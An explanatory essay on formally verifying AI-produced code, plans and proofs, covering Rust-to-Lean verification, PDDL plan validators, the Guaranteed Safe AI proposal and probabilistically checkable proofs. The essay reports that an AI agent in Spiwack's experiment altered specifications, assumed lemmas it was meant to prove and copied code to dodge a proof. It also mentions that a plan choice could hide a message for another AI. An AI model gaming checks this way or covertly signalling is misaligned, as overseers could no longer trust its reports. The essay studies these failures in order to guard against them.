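The company Runtime Verification translates existing Rust code into Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applied this method to eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero. These projects produce short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly, so a bug in them could invalidate every such proof.

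Their strongest result is about a function that combines two values of a polynomial into one value of a smaller polynomial. They proved that it matches the mathematical definition and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. The proof requires all inputs to be below a prime *p* whose square fits in 64 bits, so the product of any two inputs fits too. However, Aeneas couldn't translate Plonky3's original function, which works for many types of number, so the team rewrote it for one type and verified that version. They say the two versions are equivalent, but the Lean proof doesn't cover this.

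AI provers contributed less here than in the xv6 project. Klaus and colleagues credit an AI named Aleph with proving two theorems about a function that computes how much to shrink a problem in one round. The theorems establish that the result never exceeds either of two limits, which would also be true of a function that always returned 0. The summary table lists six theorems about this function as proved, but according to the text, four of them still have `sorry` in place of a proof. People had to do the harder work, such as finding facts that stay true throughout a loop.

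The company then turned to Binder, the part of Android's Linux kernel that apps use to communicate with system services. Binder runs on over three billion devices. In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, Klaus (2026) writes that the team first asked the maintainers what was worth proving. Binder's maintainer said it was worth proving that the code never panics, whatever bytes an app sends, and that it later cleans up exactly the objects it created.

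The team has proved the first property, but only for the component that reads incoming bytes, which either returns a valid object or reports an error. A component that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. The clean-up property and the rest of the driver are still unproved.

Here too, the team had to rewrite some of the code, because Aeneas can't handle a Rust feature that lets the same bytes represent different kinds of object. They replaced it with a plain array of 40 bytes. Compile-time checks confirm that every piece of data is at the same position as in the real kernel. The proof also takes one fact about the sizes of data types as an axiom.

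Klaus reports that the first translation tool, Charon, handled every language feature in the kernel's 92,000 lines of Rust. That's encouraging, but the failure on Binder came from Aeneas, the next tool.

### What the proofs can't cover

Nobody has proved that the translators used in these projects are correct. Besides the 11 bugs in xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in a tool that translates a model of the processor into Lean. In the original model, "A and B" means that the computer skips B if A is false. The translation always ran both, which could change the result if B had side effects. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences in meaning between some Rust code and its translation by Hax, a translator they use.

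A proof also can't cover hardware behaviour that its model leaves out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took their processor model from RISC-V International, the organisation behind the processor's design, and still found a bug in it. They wrote the models of the memory and devices themselves, then compared the whole model with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip. These comparisons are tests, so they can miss things as other tests do. (Models of the physical world outside the computer are harder still.)

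Most of these specifications don't cover running time. Aeneas turns a Rust function into a mathematical function, which has an output but no running time. A proof about the output therefore can't show that a cryptographic function takes equally long for every secret key. If the time depends on the key, an attacker who measures it may be able to work out the key.

Some requirements are too vague to state formally, such as that a program should be easy to use. Others seem precise but turn out to be ambiguous when someone tries to formalize them, like the 13 CLEVER descriptions that had two reasonable meanings. Asking the maintainers, as Klaus's team did, helps to find properties that matter and can be stated formally, but it doesn't produce a complete specification.

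### A sceptical experiment

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tested whether a programmer could write only the specification and leave the rest to an AI. Spiwack, who has a PhD in the subject and works for the software company Tweag, chose a small SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. He wrote the specification in Rocq, and an AI agent wrote nearly all the code and proofs.

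This was much faster than writing both the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without a proof. He needed about 50 lines to state the solver's invariant, the property that must stay true as it runs, and he got it wrong at first. Generating the proofs seemed to take roughly 100 times as much AI usage as generating the code, and he usually used up his weekly allowance in under two days.

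He also had to watch the agent closely. It changed specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Since a specification doesn't cover how the code works, he still had to read the code carefully, and he found much of it slow and badly written.

Spiwack is right that specifications are partial, as they are in every real system above. CLEVER's 80 faulty references show that experts make mistakes even with short functions. The agent's tricks are also typical, but automatic checks can stop many of them. Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes an assumed lemma, and locking the specification file keeps the agent from changing it. Spiwack recommends keeping important statements separate from the proofs so that changes stand out. The worthless theorem about power failures in the xv6 project suggests that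 people also need to read those statements regularly.

His conclusion about speed is less general, because it comes from one small program and compares a program with a proof to one without. For code that needs a proof anyway, his experience supports using AI. Klaus and colleagues describe two famous earlier projects, a verified kernel and a verified compiler, as each taking many person-years, so 102 days for xv6 is a big improvement, even though the systems aren't directly comparable. The developers' slides also quote Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, as saying "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

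His comparison also assumes that a person would otherwise write the program. If an AI writes it, somebody has to check the result, and a proof can replace part of that work. Proofs can replace the most checking in code like Binder's, where a short statement such as "never panics" covers every input an attacker could send. The command-line interface in Spiwack's project had no useful specification, so people would have to test and read that part no matter how good AI provers become.

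## Can plans and other outputs be put in a checkable format?

A simple program can check a plan if somebody has first written a planning model, which describes the part of the world that the plan depends on. The model consists of possible states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. People usually write these models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

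Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. The action of driving might look like this in PDDL:

```lisp
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
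```

The words that start with a question mark stand for any truck and any two cities. A truck can drive if it is in the first city and the two cities are connected. Afterwards it is in the second city and no longer in the first.

### Checking a three-step plan

The truck and the package both start in Paris, which is connected to London. The goal is to get the package to London.

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | State afterwards |
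|---|---|---|---|
| Load the package in Paris | Truck and package are both in Paris | Yes | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck is in Paris, and the cities are connected | Yes | Truck in London, package in truck |
| Unload the package in London | Truck is in London, and the package is in it | Yes | Truck and package in London |

All the preconditions hold and the final state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. VAL, a program for validating plans, checks longer ones the same way. If the truck had driven first, VAL would reject the plan at the second step, because the truck would be in London and the package still in Paris. A valid plan needs no separate proof, because the validator can check the list of actions directly.

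Showing that a plan is the shortest possible is usually much harder. In this example it's easy, because the package can reach London only in the truck, so every plan must include loading, driving and unloading. In a large problem, somebody would have to rule out an enormous number of shorter plans. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for valid plans in their experiments, and say that traditional planning software still has a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest.

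A valid plan may also be unsafe. Suppose the truck must never carry the package through a certain city. A program can check every intermediate state against that rule, but only if somebody has written the rule down.

People may want proof that a plan is the only valid one. If there were two trucks in Paris, an AI could use either, and its choice could carry a hidden message to another AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is unique, so the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. But few practical tasks have a single solution. Even with one truck, a plan that sent it to London and back before loading would be valid if the road ran both ways. The post therefore also suggests a weaker requirement, a limit on how much information the choice of solution can carry.

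### Plans that depend on what happens

An AI agent often can't list all its steps in advance, because its next step depends on what a tool returns. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks plans whose steps depend on tool results before the agent carries them out. The system uses Dafny to prove that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no run breaks the stated policies. At each point in the plan, it keeps a formula that covers every value the plan's variables could have. After a tool call, it adds to the formula whatever the tool's specification guarantees about the result.

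Suppose an agent may refund an order only if the customer has paid. A plan that looks up the order and issues a refund only if the lookup returns "paid" would pass verification. But the proof holds only if the lookup meets its specification. If the database is out of date, the agent could follow its verified plan exactly and still refund an order that nobody paid for.

A proof can also cover many tasks at once. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a program that produces plans, and a formal proof shows that the program works for every valid task in a domain. For the truck, that would mean every map and every set of packages the domain allows.

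*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that model checking, a common way to verify plans, becomes impractical as plans get longer and involve more facts. Having a language model criticize the plan is easier but gives no guarantee. One such critic found at most 90% of what it was supposed to find. A model that writes an unsafe plan may also defend it when asked to check it.

### Language models with a validator

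*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) popularised the idea of pairing language models with validators. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. GPT-4 was also bad at checking its own answers. When it had to colour the points of a network so that connected points had different colours, it sometimes rejected correct answers it had found and ended with a wrong one.

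In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a plan, external critics check it, and the model receives their objections and tries again. With VAL as the critic, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds in Blocks World, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, and to 70% in a delivery domain. Although VAL can reject bad plans, the model still has to come up with a good one, and its success rate reached only about 10% when the researchers disguised Blocks World by renaming its actions and objects.

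Newer models are much better at this. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. The language models had no tools and got no feedback from VAL. The traditional planners had 30 minutes for each task on a single processor core. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names, which doesn't affect traditional planners.

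| System | Tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (traditional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (traditional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

This makes the claim in the 2024 paper's title out of date, at least for tasks like these. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still calls the planning ability of language models "contested", but the failures it cites are from earlier models.

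A validator is still as useful as before, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and without VAL a user couldn't easily tell which ones. A validator also lets people combine systems that are good at different things. In one domain Gemini solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in another Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who ran both and kept any plan that VAL accepted would have solved at least 279 tasks.

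The language models needed vastly more computing than the planners, so a traditional planner is often worth trying first when a task already exists in PDDL. A language model can instead translate a task into PDDL for a planner to solve. In one set-up in *SokoBench* (2026), the model describes a box-pushing puzzle in PDDL, using rules that people have written and verified, and a planner solves it. This was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

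When a model writes the task description and a planner solves it, the possible error moves from the plan to the description. If the model puts a wall in the wrong place, the planner will return a valid solution to a different puzzle. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives models up to five rounds of feedback from a validator, which checks that the description is well formed, and a planner, which tries to solve it. Neither tool closes the specification gap, because a description can be well formed and solvable but describe the wrong task.

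### When a valid plan fails

Kambhampati and colleagues describe a plan that passes VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model". The model of the truck contains no fuel, traffic or customs checks, and it represents the English Channel as a road. A strike at the Channel Tunnel could stop the delivery without making the proof wrong. People could add the tunnel's status to the model, but somebody would then have to supply the current status, and the next problem might be something else they left out.

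In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson describes how engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not a short circuit or a failed landing. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

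A travel plan can also have its facts right and still disappoint the user. *VeriTrip* (2026) tested agents that planned trips using information from the open web. Their scores for meeting users' wishes fell sharply on complex requests, by about 28% for OpenAI's o3. The paper attributes this to the agents concentrating on checking facts and neglecting the overall requirements. A validator can help with these requirements only if someone has stated them. LLM-Modulo raised success rates on an earlier travel benchmark about sixfold, but *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) points out that the test used simplified requests with little information about travellers' preferences.

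### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this kind of check to control powerful AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in that model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the truck example, the PDDL description is the world model, a rule about forbidden cities would be the specification, and VAL could be the verifier.

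The proposal differs from ordinary planning mainly in how it treats uncertainty. A world model can give a range instead of an exact prediction. If the drive takes between 6 and 12 hours, the verifier has to show that the package arrives on time for every duration in that range. Such a range is called a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Using one can make the check too strict. With a 10-hour deadline, the plan would fail even if the truck nearly always took 7 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, with a set of possible behaviours, and checking the specification against all of them.

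They also explain how to allow for errors in the model itself. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan with *n* steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, that probability is about 90% if ε is 1 in 10,000, but only 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000. The formula is useful only if people know ε, which they have to estimate from observations of the world.

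The paper ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that an accurate simulator isn't enough for safety, which also depends on factors such as the observations that go into the model and how the system acts on its predictions.

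Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That's a real advantage because other people can then inspect and criticize the assumptions, though they may still be false.

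Much of the dispute is about how detailed a model has to be. One proposed use is a DNA-making machine that comes with a proof that it can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating an entire human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that this precision is unnecessary. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins could let it into human cells, by checking each one against the proteins on the cells' surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

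The narrower question is clearly easier, but it covers fewer dangers. Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, in which case the virus's ability to enter cells wouldn't matter. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even the basic biology is missing, and the full system described in the reply is, by its own account, beyond current capabilities.

The reply also proposes monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup system if observations stop matching the model. The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it still is. So a commenter on the post seems wrong to call the proposal "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The backup also makes the proof easier, because the verifier only has to show that for the next few steps the backup could still bring the system back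 to safety, not that the main system will always be safe.

The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. The reply concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, chaotic systems, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and software. But the post also presents it as a way to use AI systems that could exploit human psychology, and another commenter asks how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The suggestion to check every possible behaviour doesn't answer this, because almost any plan would probably fail if it had to allow for everything a manipulated person might do.

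The largest test of the proposal has since moved towards software. ARIA, a British research funding agency, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple originally directed. In November 2025 it cancelled plans to train specialized AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million to tools for formal modelling and verification, and that its first applications would be in cybersecurity. She also thought countries were less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind such checks. Cybersecurity work can often be done without a world model, though none of this shows that world models for physical systems are impossible.

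### Five conditions for any task

An AI can deliver any output with a useful proof if five conditions hold:

1. Someone can state the claim formally.
2. Its truth depends only on what is in the formal model.
3. It has a certificate short enough to check.
4. The AI can find that certificate.
5. A person can judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

The table applies these conditions to seven kinds of output.

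| Output | 1. Formal claim | 2. Depends only on the model | 3. Feasible certificate | 4. AI can find it | 5. Person can judge the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization result with a dual solution | Yes | Yes, for the given figures | Yes | Yes, with standard software | Yes, if they know the business |
| Proof that a formula is unsatisfiable | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Depends on what the formula represents |
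| Best move in generalized chess | Yes | Yes | None known in general | Only in easier positions | Yes |
| Weather forecast | Yes | No | Only for the calculation | For the calculation | Yes |
| Medical recommendation | Partly | No | Only for doses and fixed rules | For those parts | A doctor could |
| Literature summary | Partly | No | Only for quotations and figures | For those parts | Yes, for those parts |
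| Research strategy | Partly | No | Only for the budget and timetable | For those parts | Partly, since goals are disputed |

The first row shows that a claim about the best solution can have a very short certificate. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on each tray of bread and £2 on each tray of cakes. It can bake at most 4 trays in total, of which at most 2 can be bread. An AI recommends *x* = 2 trays of bread and *y* = 2 of cakes, for £10. To prove that nothing earns more, it supplies two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Doubling *x* + *y* ≤ 4 gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and adding *x* ≤ 2 gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10. The multipliers are the dual solution, and every linear problem with a best solution has one. (If the bakery's profit on bread is really £1, the proof is still valid but the advice is bad.)

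A formula is unsatisfiable if no choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. For example, a formula that requires all four of these conditions is unsatisfiable: *p* or *q*; *p* or not *q*; not *p* or *q*; not *p* or not *q*. The first two can both hold only if *p* is true, and the last two only if *p* is false. Larger proofs combine many steps like these. Computers can check most proofs easily, but for some formulas the shortest known proofs are enormous.

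Generalized chess is chess on a board of any size. The rules are completely formal, so the first two conditions hold. The trouble is that a proof that a move wins has to include an answer to every reply, then an answer to every reply after that. If the opponent has 30 options on each of ten turns, there are about 590 trillion lines of play. Some positions have shortcuts, but nobody knows a certificate that stays reasonably short for all of them. (A verifier can check some claims without short proofs by questioning the prover interactively.)

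Weather forecasts fail the second condition instead. "At least one millimetre of rain will fall at Heathrow tomorrow" is precise and easy to understand. A proof could show that a computer correctly calculated this forecast from a set of measurements and equations, but not that the rain will fall, because that depends on the atmosphere. Ammann suggests that people may have to verify consistency instead of correctness in scientific modelling. For a forecast, this could mean proving that the model conserves the total amount of water, or that its predictions for neighbouring regions agree. Comparing past forecasts with the actual weather is still the best way to judge whether to believe the next one.

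The last three outputs contain words that are hard to define. "Should" in a medical recommendation depends on what the patient wants as well as biology. A program can confirm that every quotation in a literature summary appears in its source, but whether the summary is fair depends on what it leaves out. For a research strategy, a program can check that no experiment starts before its equipment arrives, but not that the experiments are worth doing.

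### Is most of what people care about mathematical?

The five conditions help test Miranda's claim that most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically. He argues that if it can, many problems of supervising AI reduce to asking the right question. He finds probability theory "surprisingly accommodating", though he doesn't mean that a formal description in Lean could replace a relationship.

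Even if he's right about what mathematics can express, that satisfies only the first condition. Questions about the rain at Heathrow or the best move in chess are easy to express precisely, but a person can ask them without getting an answer that a kernel can check.

Even when a claim gives a probability, someone has to judge the assumptions behind it. For example, a doctor might say that a patient has at least an 80% chance of recovering with a certain drug. A proof can derive this figure from the results of a trial and the assumption that the patient resembles the people in it. Deciding whether that assumption is reasonable is often the hardest part of the doctor's job.

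Dalrymple and colleagues don't rely on Miranda's claim. The top level of their scale for safety specifications "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts", but they also accept much more limited specifications, such as a guarantee that a robot avoids collisions. They describe "harm" as a vague word with disputed edge cases and look for substitutes that are easier to define, which is a more realistic aim. Miranda's argument works well for mathematics and some software, but for most other outputs people have to check the evidence as well as the question.

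### Checkable parts of an informal report

An AI can still make part of an informal answer checkable. Suppose it recommends that a hospital stock 120 doses of a drug, because it expects 1,000 patients, assumes that 10% of them will need one dose each, and adds a 20% safety margin. A program can confirm that 1,000 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 120, so the reader can focus on whether the 10% assumption is right. Checking the arithmetic this way matters more when a report contains hundreds of calculations.

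The AI could give a more useful proof showing that 120 doses are enough for 1,000 patients as long as no more than 12% need one. The reader then knows how wrong the assumption can be before the advice fails. A doctor may not know whether the true share is 9% or 11% but still be confident that it's below 12%. The ranges in a world model work the same way on a larger scale.

Partial checks can also each cover a different aspect of one plan. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to planning a NASA mission, where each specialist can at best give a "no objection" certificate. One might check the power supply and another the timetable. Nobody certifies the whole mission, but a plan that has passed all these checks is much safer than an unexamined one.

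The main danger is that readers will trust the unchecked parts more because some parts have passed. The verifier may also check the wrong thing. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that gave the right verdict on all 42 test cases but failed in use because the language model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. The verifier also never received the final answer. In the hospital report, a program could approve the calculation of 120 doses even if the final recommendation was for 210. Software can prevent this mismatch by inserting the verified number into the text, and it can mark the 10% as an assumption wherever the report relies on it.

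## How can a proof be encoded so that a few random samples check it?

Checking a few random steps of an ordinary proof is almost useless, because a single false step can prove a false theorem. If one step in a million-step proof is wrong, a verifier that reads 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. For a 50% chance, it would have to read half the proof.

Spot checks work well when errors are common. If 1% of the steps were wrong, 1,000 random samples would miss them all only about 0.004% of the time. Walfish and Blumberg note in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that auditing a small sample of the work done by rented computers likewise assumes that any wrong results are fairly frequent. The encoding in the second step of the proposal makes this assumption true by rewriting the proof so that any attempt to prove something false leads to errors in a large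 share of the places a verifier might check.

### What the PCP theorem guarantees

A proof encoded this way is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. According to Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, six computer scientists proved in two papers in 1992 that such encodings exist for a very wide class of claims. The class, called NP, contains every kind of claim for which a computer can check an ordinary proof efficiently, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length *n*. For each such kind of claim, the PCP theorem guarantees an encoding and a verifier with these properties:

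- The verifier uses a number of random bits proportional to log *n*.
- It reads a constant number of bits of the encoded proof, however long the proof is.
- If the claim is true and the proof is correct, it always accepts.
- If the claim is false, it rejects any alleged proof with probability at least 1/2.

In symbols, NP = PCP(O(log *n*), O(1)), where the brackets give the number of random bits and the number of bits read.

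The verifier needs random bits only to choose which places in the proof to read. Forty bits can pick one of about a trillion combinations of places, so checking even a huge proof takes few random bits.

The soundness error is the largest probability that a verifier accepts a false claim. An error of 1/2 is far too high for one run, but the verifier can repeat the test with new random bits and reject if any run fails. After 20 independent runs, the soundness error is at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Johan Håstad showed in 1997 that each run needs to read only three bits, if the verifier may very occasionally reject a correct proof and the error may be slightly above 1/2. Twenty runs would then read 60 bits.

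These probabilities come from the verifier's random choices and don't depend on how often an AI makes mistakes. They hold even if the proof's author knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power to fool it.

### Why formal proofs qualify

The theorem applies to the claim "this statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols", as long as a computer can check a proof of that length efficiently. It doesn't apply to the claim that a statement has a proof of any length, because no program can decide that for every statement.

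A Lean proof may not contain enough detail for this, because a single word in it can make the kernel do a very long calculation. The remedy is to include the intermediate steps of the check in the proof, so that *n* reflects the work of checking it. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) similarly suggests padding a proof until the time needed to check it is nearly proportional to its length.

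"Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time", published a year before the PCP theorem, is partly about very long mathematical proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which was spread over an estimated 15,000 pages and which probably no one person had checked in full. The paper shows how to turn any formal proof into what it calls a transparent proof. The verifier's running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, though the number of bits it reads is not constant. Even enormous numbers have small logarithms; the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. The paper describes "a single reliable PC" supervising a herd of supercomputers with unreliable software. The PC corresponds to the weak verifier in the proposal.

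### From a checker's run to local equations

The encoding starts with a table that records a proof checker's run. Each row shows the checker's state at one step, meaning which instruction it is carrying out and what it is reading or writing. The first row has to match the statement, and the last has to show that the checker accepted.

Each row must follow from the one before it by the checker's rules, so a short equation can relate each pair of neighbouring rows. If the statement has no proof, no table can satisfy all the equations, but a carefully faked table might violate only one of them.

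Memory causes a difficulty because a checker often looks up a lemma that it stored millions of rows earlier. Babai and colleagues solve this by sorting a second copy of the table so that each use of a memory cell is next to the previous one. A wrong lookup then appears as a conflict between neighbouring rows. All the equations are now local, meaning that each involves only a few entries, but finding one that fails could still require reading the whole table.

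### From equations to polynomials

Encoding a proof with polynomials makes a single wrong step visible in many places. Suppose a computer starts with 1 and doubles it three times, giving 1, 2, 4, 8. A cheat who wants to claim that the result is 10 writes 1, 2, 5, 10, in which only the step from 2 to 5 is wrong.

To encode a list of four numbers, the prover (whoever supplies the proof) finds the only polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes these values at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. For the cheat's list, this is *x*² + 1. The prover then extends the table by calculating the polynomial's values at many more points.

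| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list, extended | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 26 | 42 | 64 |
| Cheat's list, extended | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 37 | 50 |

Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three points. These two agree at 0, 1 and 5, so if both tables had 1,000 entries, they would differ in 997 of them.

The verifier doesn't have the correct table to compare with, but it knows the doubling rule. Call the polynomial in the proof *P*. The rule requires *P*(*x* + 1) − 2*P*(*x*) to be zero at *x* = 0, 1 and 2, which are the three steps of the run. (It doesn't have to hold in the extension, where 15 isn't twice 8.) A polynomial is zero at those three points exactly when it is a multiple of *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). So the prover also has to supply a multiplier *q* for which

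*P*(*x* + 1) − 2*P*(*x*) = *q* × *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2).

For the correct list, *q* = −1/6 makes the two sides equal for every *x*. At *x* = 4, for example, the left side is 26 − 30 = −4 and the right side is −1/6 × 24 = −4. For the cheat's list, the left side is 2*x* − *x*², and the two sides are equal for at most three values of *x*, whatever *q* the cheat chooses.

The verifier therefore picks one *x* at random from 0 to 999, reads *P*(*x*), *P*(*x* + 1) and *q*, and tests the equation. This exposes the cheat at least 99.7% of the time. The verifier also reads *P*(0) and *P*(3) to check that the run starts with 1 and ends with the claimed result.

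With a million doublings, the two sides could be equal at up to a million points, so the table has to be longer. If it has 100 million entries, one random test still catches a cheat at least 99% of the time. A random look at one step of the original list would find a single false step only 0.0001% of the time. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so the numbers don't grow out of control.)

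### When the table isn't a polynomial

This assumes that the table contains the values of a polynomial of low degree. A cheat could fill it with other numbers, so the verifier has to test that assumption too. When the degree is at most 3, four entries determine the polynomial, and a fifth can reveal that the table doesn't match it. But for a million steps encoded as above, the same test would need more than a million entries.

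Polynomials in several variables solve this problem. A million steps can be numbered from 000000 to 999999. If each digit is a separate variable, the polynomial needs a degree of at most 9 in each. Its degree along any straight line through the six-dimensional table is then at most 54, so 56 entries are enough to test a line. The verifier tests several random lines.

Passing this test shows only that the table is close to a polynomial, since it could miss a few wrong entries. The verifier can allow for these by working out what an entry should be from other entries on a random line through it. Babai and colleagues use this kind of correction in their own encoding, and it can recover any entry even if up to 15% of them are wrong.

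They also combine the equations differently from the doubling example. Each equation can fail by some amount, and the sum of the squares of these amounts is zero only if every equation holds. The encoded proof contains partial sums, so the verifier can check the total with a short series of questions instead of adding up every term.

The encoding doesn't have to make a proof much longer. Babai and colleagues show how to turn a proof of length *N* into one of length about *N*^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. For a proof of a billion symbols and ε = 0.1, the encoded version would be about eight times as long, ignoring constant factors. A smaller ε gives a shorter proof but increases the verifier's work. Reducing the number of bits the verifier reads to a constant takes further layers of encoding, and Woodcock and colleagues cite a description of the original argument as one of the most complicated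 proofs in the theory of computation.

### What an acceptance covers

The guarantee is about false statements, so a flawed proof of a true statement may still pass. For example, if someone changed one bit of a correct encoded proof, a verifier that reads 60 bits would almost certainly not detect the change. Babai and colleagues say that acceptance doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct as given. In their system, though, a proof with a noticeable chance of acceptance contains enough information to reconstruct a correct one.

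A verifier that reads the whole proof would find the changed bit, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the proof's lemmas.

The verifier must also establish exactly which statement the proof is for. If it only sampled the definitions, it could easily miss a small change, like the one that made every number "even" in the first Lean example. The simplest solution is for the verifier to read the whole statement and every definition it depends on. Babai and colleagues expected a self-contained statement in a subject like topology to include a lot of textbook material, so they require the statement to be written in an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different texts differ in at least 75% of their symbols, so a small sample can tell them apart.

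Finally, the prover has to commit to the proof before the verifier chooses its samples. In the doubling example, a cheat who knew the verifier would pick *x* = 400 could make up any values for *P*(400) and *P*(401) and then calculate a *q* that fits. This can happen whenever the encoded proof stays on the prover's computer and the verifier asks for entries over a network. Babai and colleagues suggest running a second copy of the prover's program separately and asking it one of the same questions. If the answers depend on what the verifier asked before, the two copies will eventually give different answers.

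### Commitments and SNARKs

A cryptographic commitment does the same job with a single prover. It relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

The prover cuts the encoded proof into blocks and calculates a fingerprint for each. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one, the root, is left. The prover sends the root to the verifier, who then chooses which blocks to inspect. With each block, the prover sends the other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. If the prover has changed the block, the result won't match the original root. A proof with a billion blocks has about 30 levels of fingerprints, so at 32 bytes per fingerprint, each inspected block comes with less than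 a kilobyte of extra data.

Joe Kilian proposed this combination of PCPs and fingerprints, and Silvio Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In Micali's version, the prover calculates the "random" choices by applying the hash function to the root. The choices can't be known before the proof is fixed, because any change to the proof changes the root and therefore the choices. The root, the inspected blocks and their fingerprints fit in one short file, which anyone can check later. Micali concludes in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness.

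This convenience weakens the guarantee in two ways. A cheat who could find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint could change the proof after committing to it, so the certificate is reliable only against provers with limited computing power. A cheat can also keep altering a false proof slightly and recalculating the choices in private until the samples pass. A soundness error of one in a million is then too high, because a computer can easily make a million attempts. With 100 runs instead of 20, the error would be about 1 in 10³⁰, and a computer trying a billion fakes per second would need tens of trillions of years to find one that passes.

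Such a certificate is now called a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Argument" means the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means a prover must possess a proof, not just know that one exists. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the proof except that it exists.

Walfish and Blumberg write that generating proofs with the original PCP construction would have taken longer than the age of the universe, even for simple computations. Today's SNARKs instead use encodings that take less computation, though many still test polynomial equations at random points.

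### SNARKs for Lean proofs

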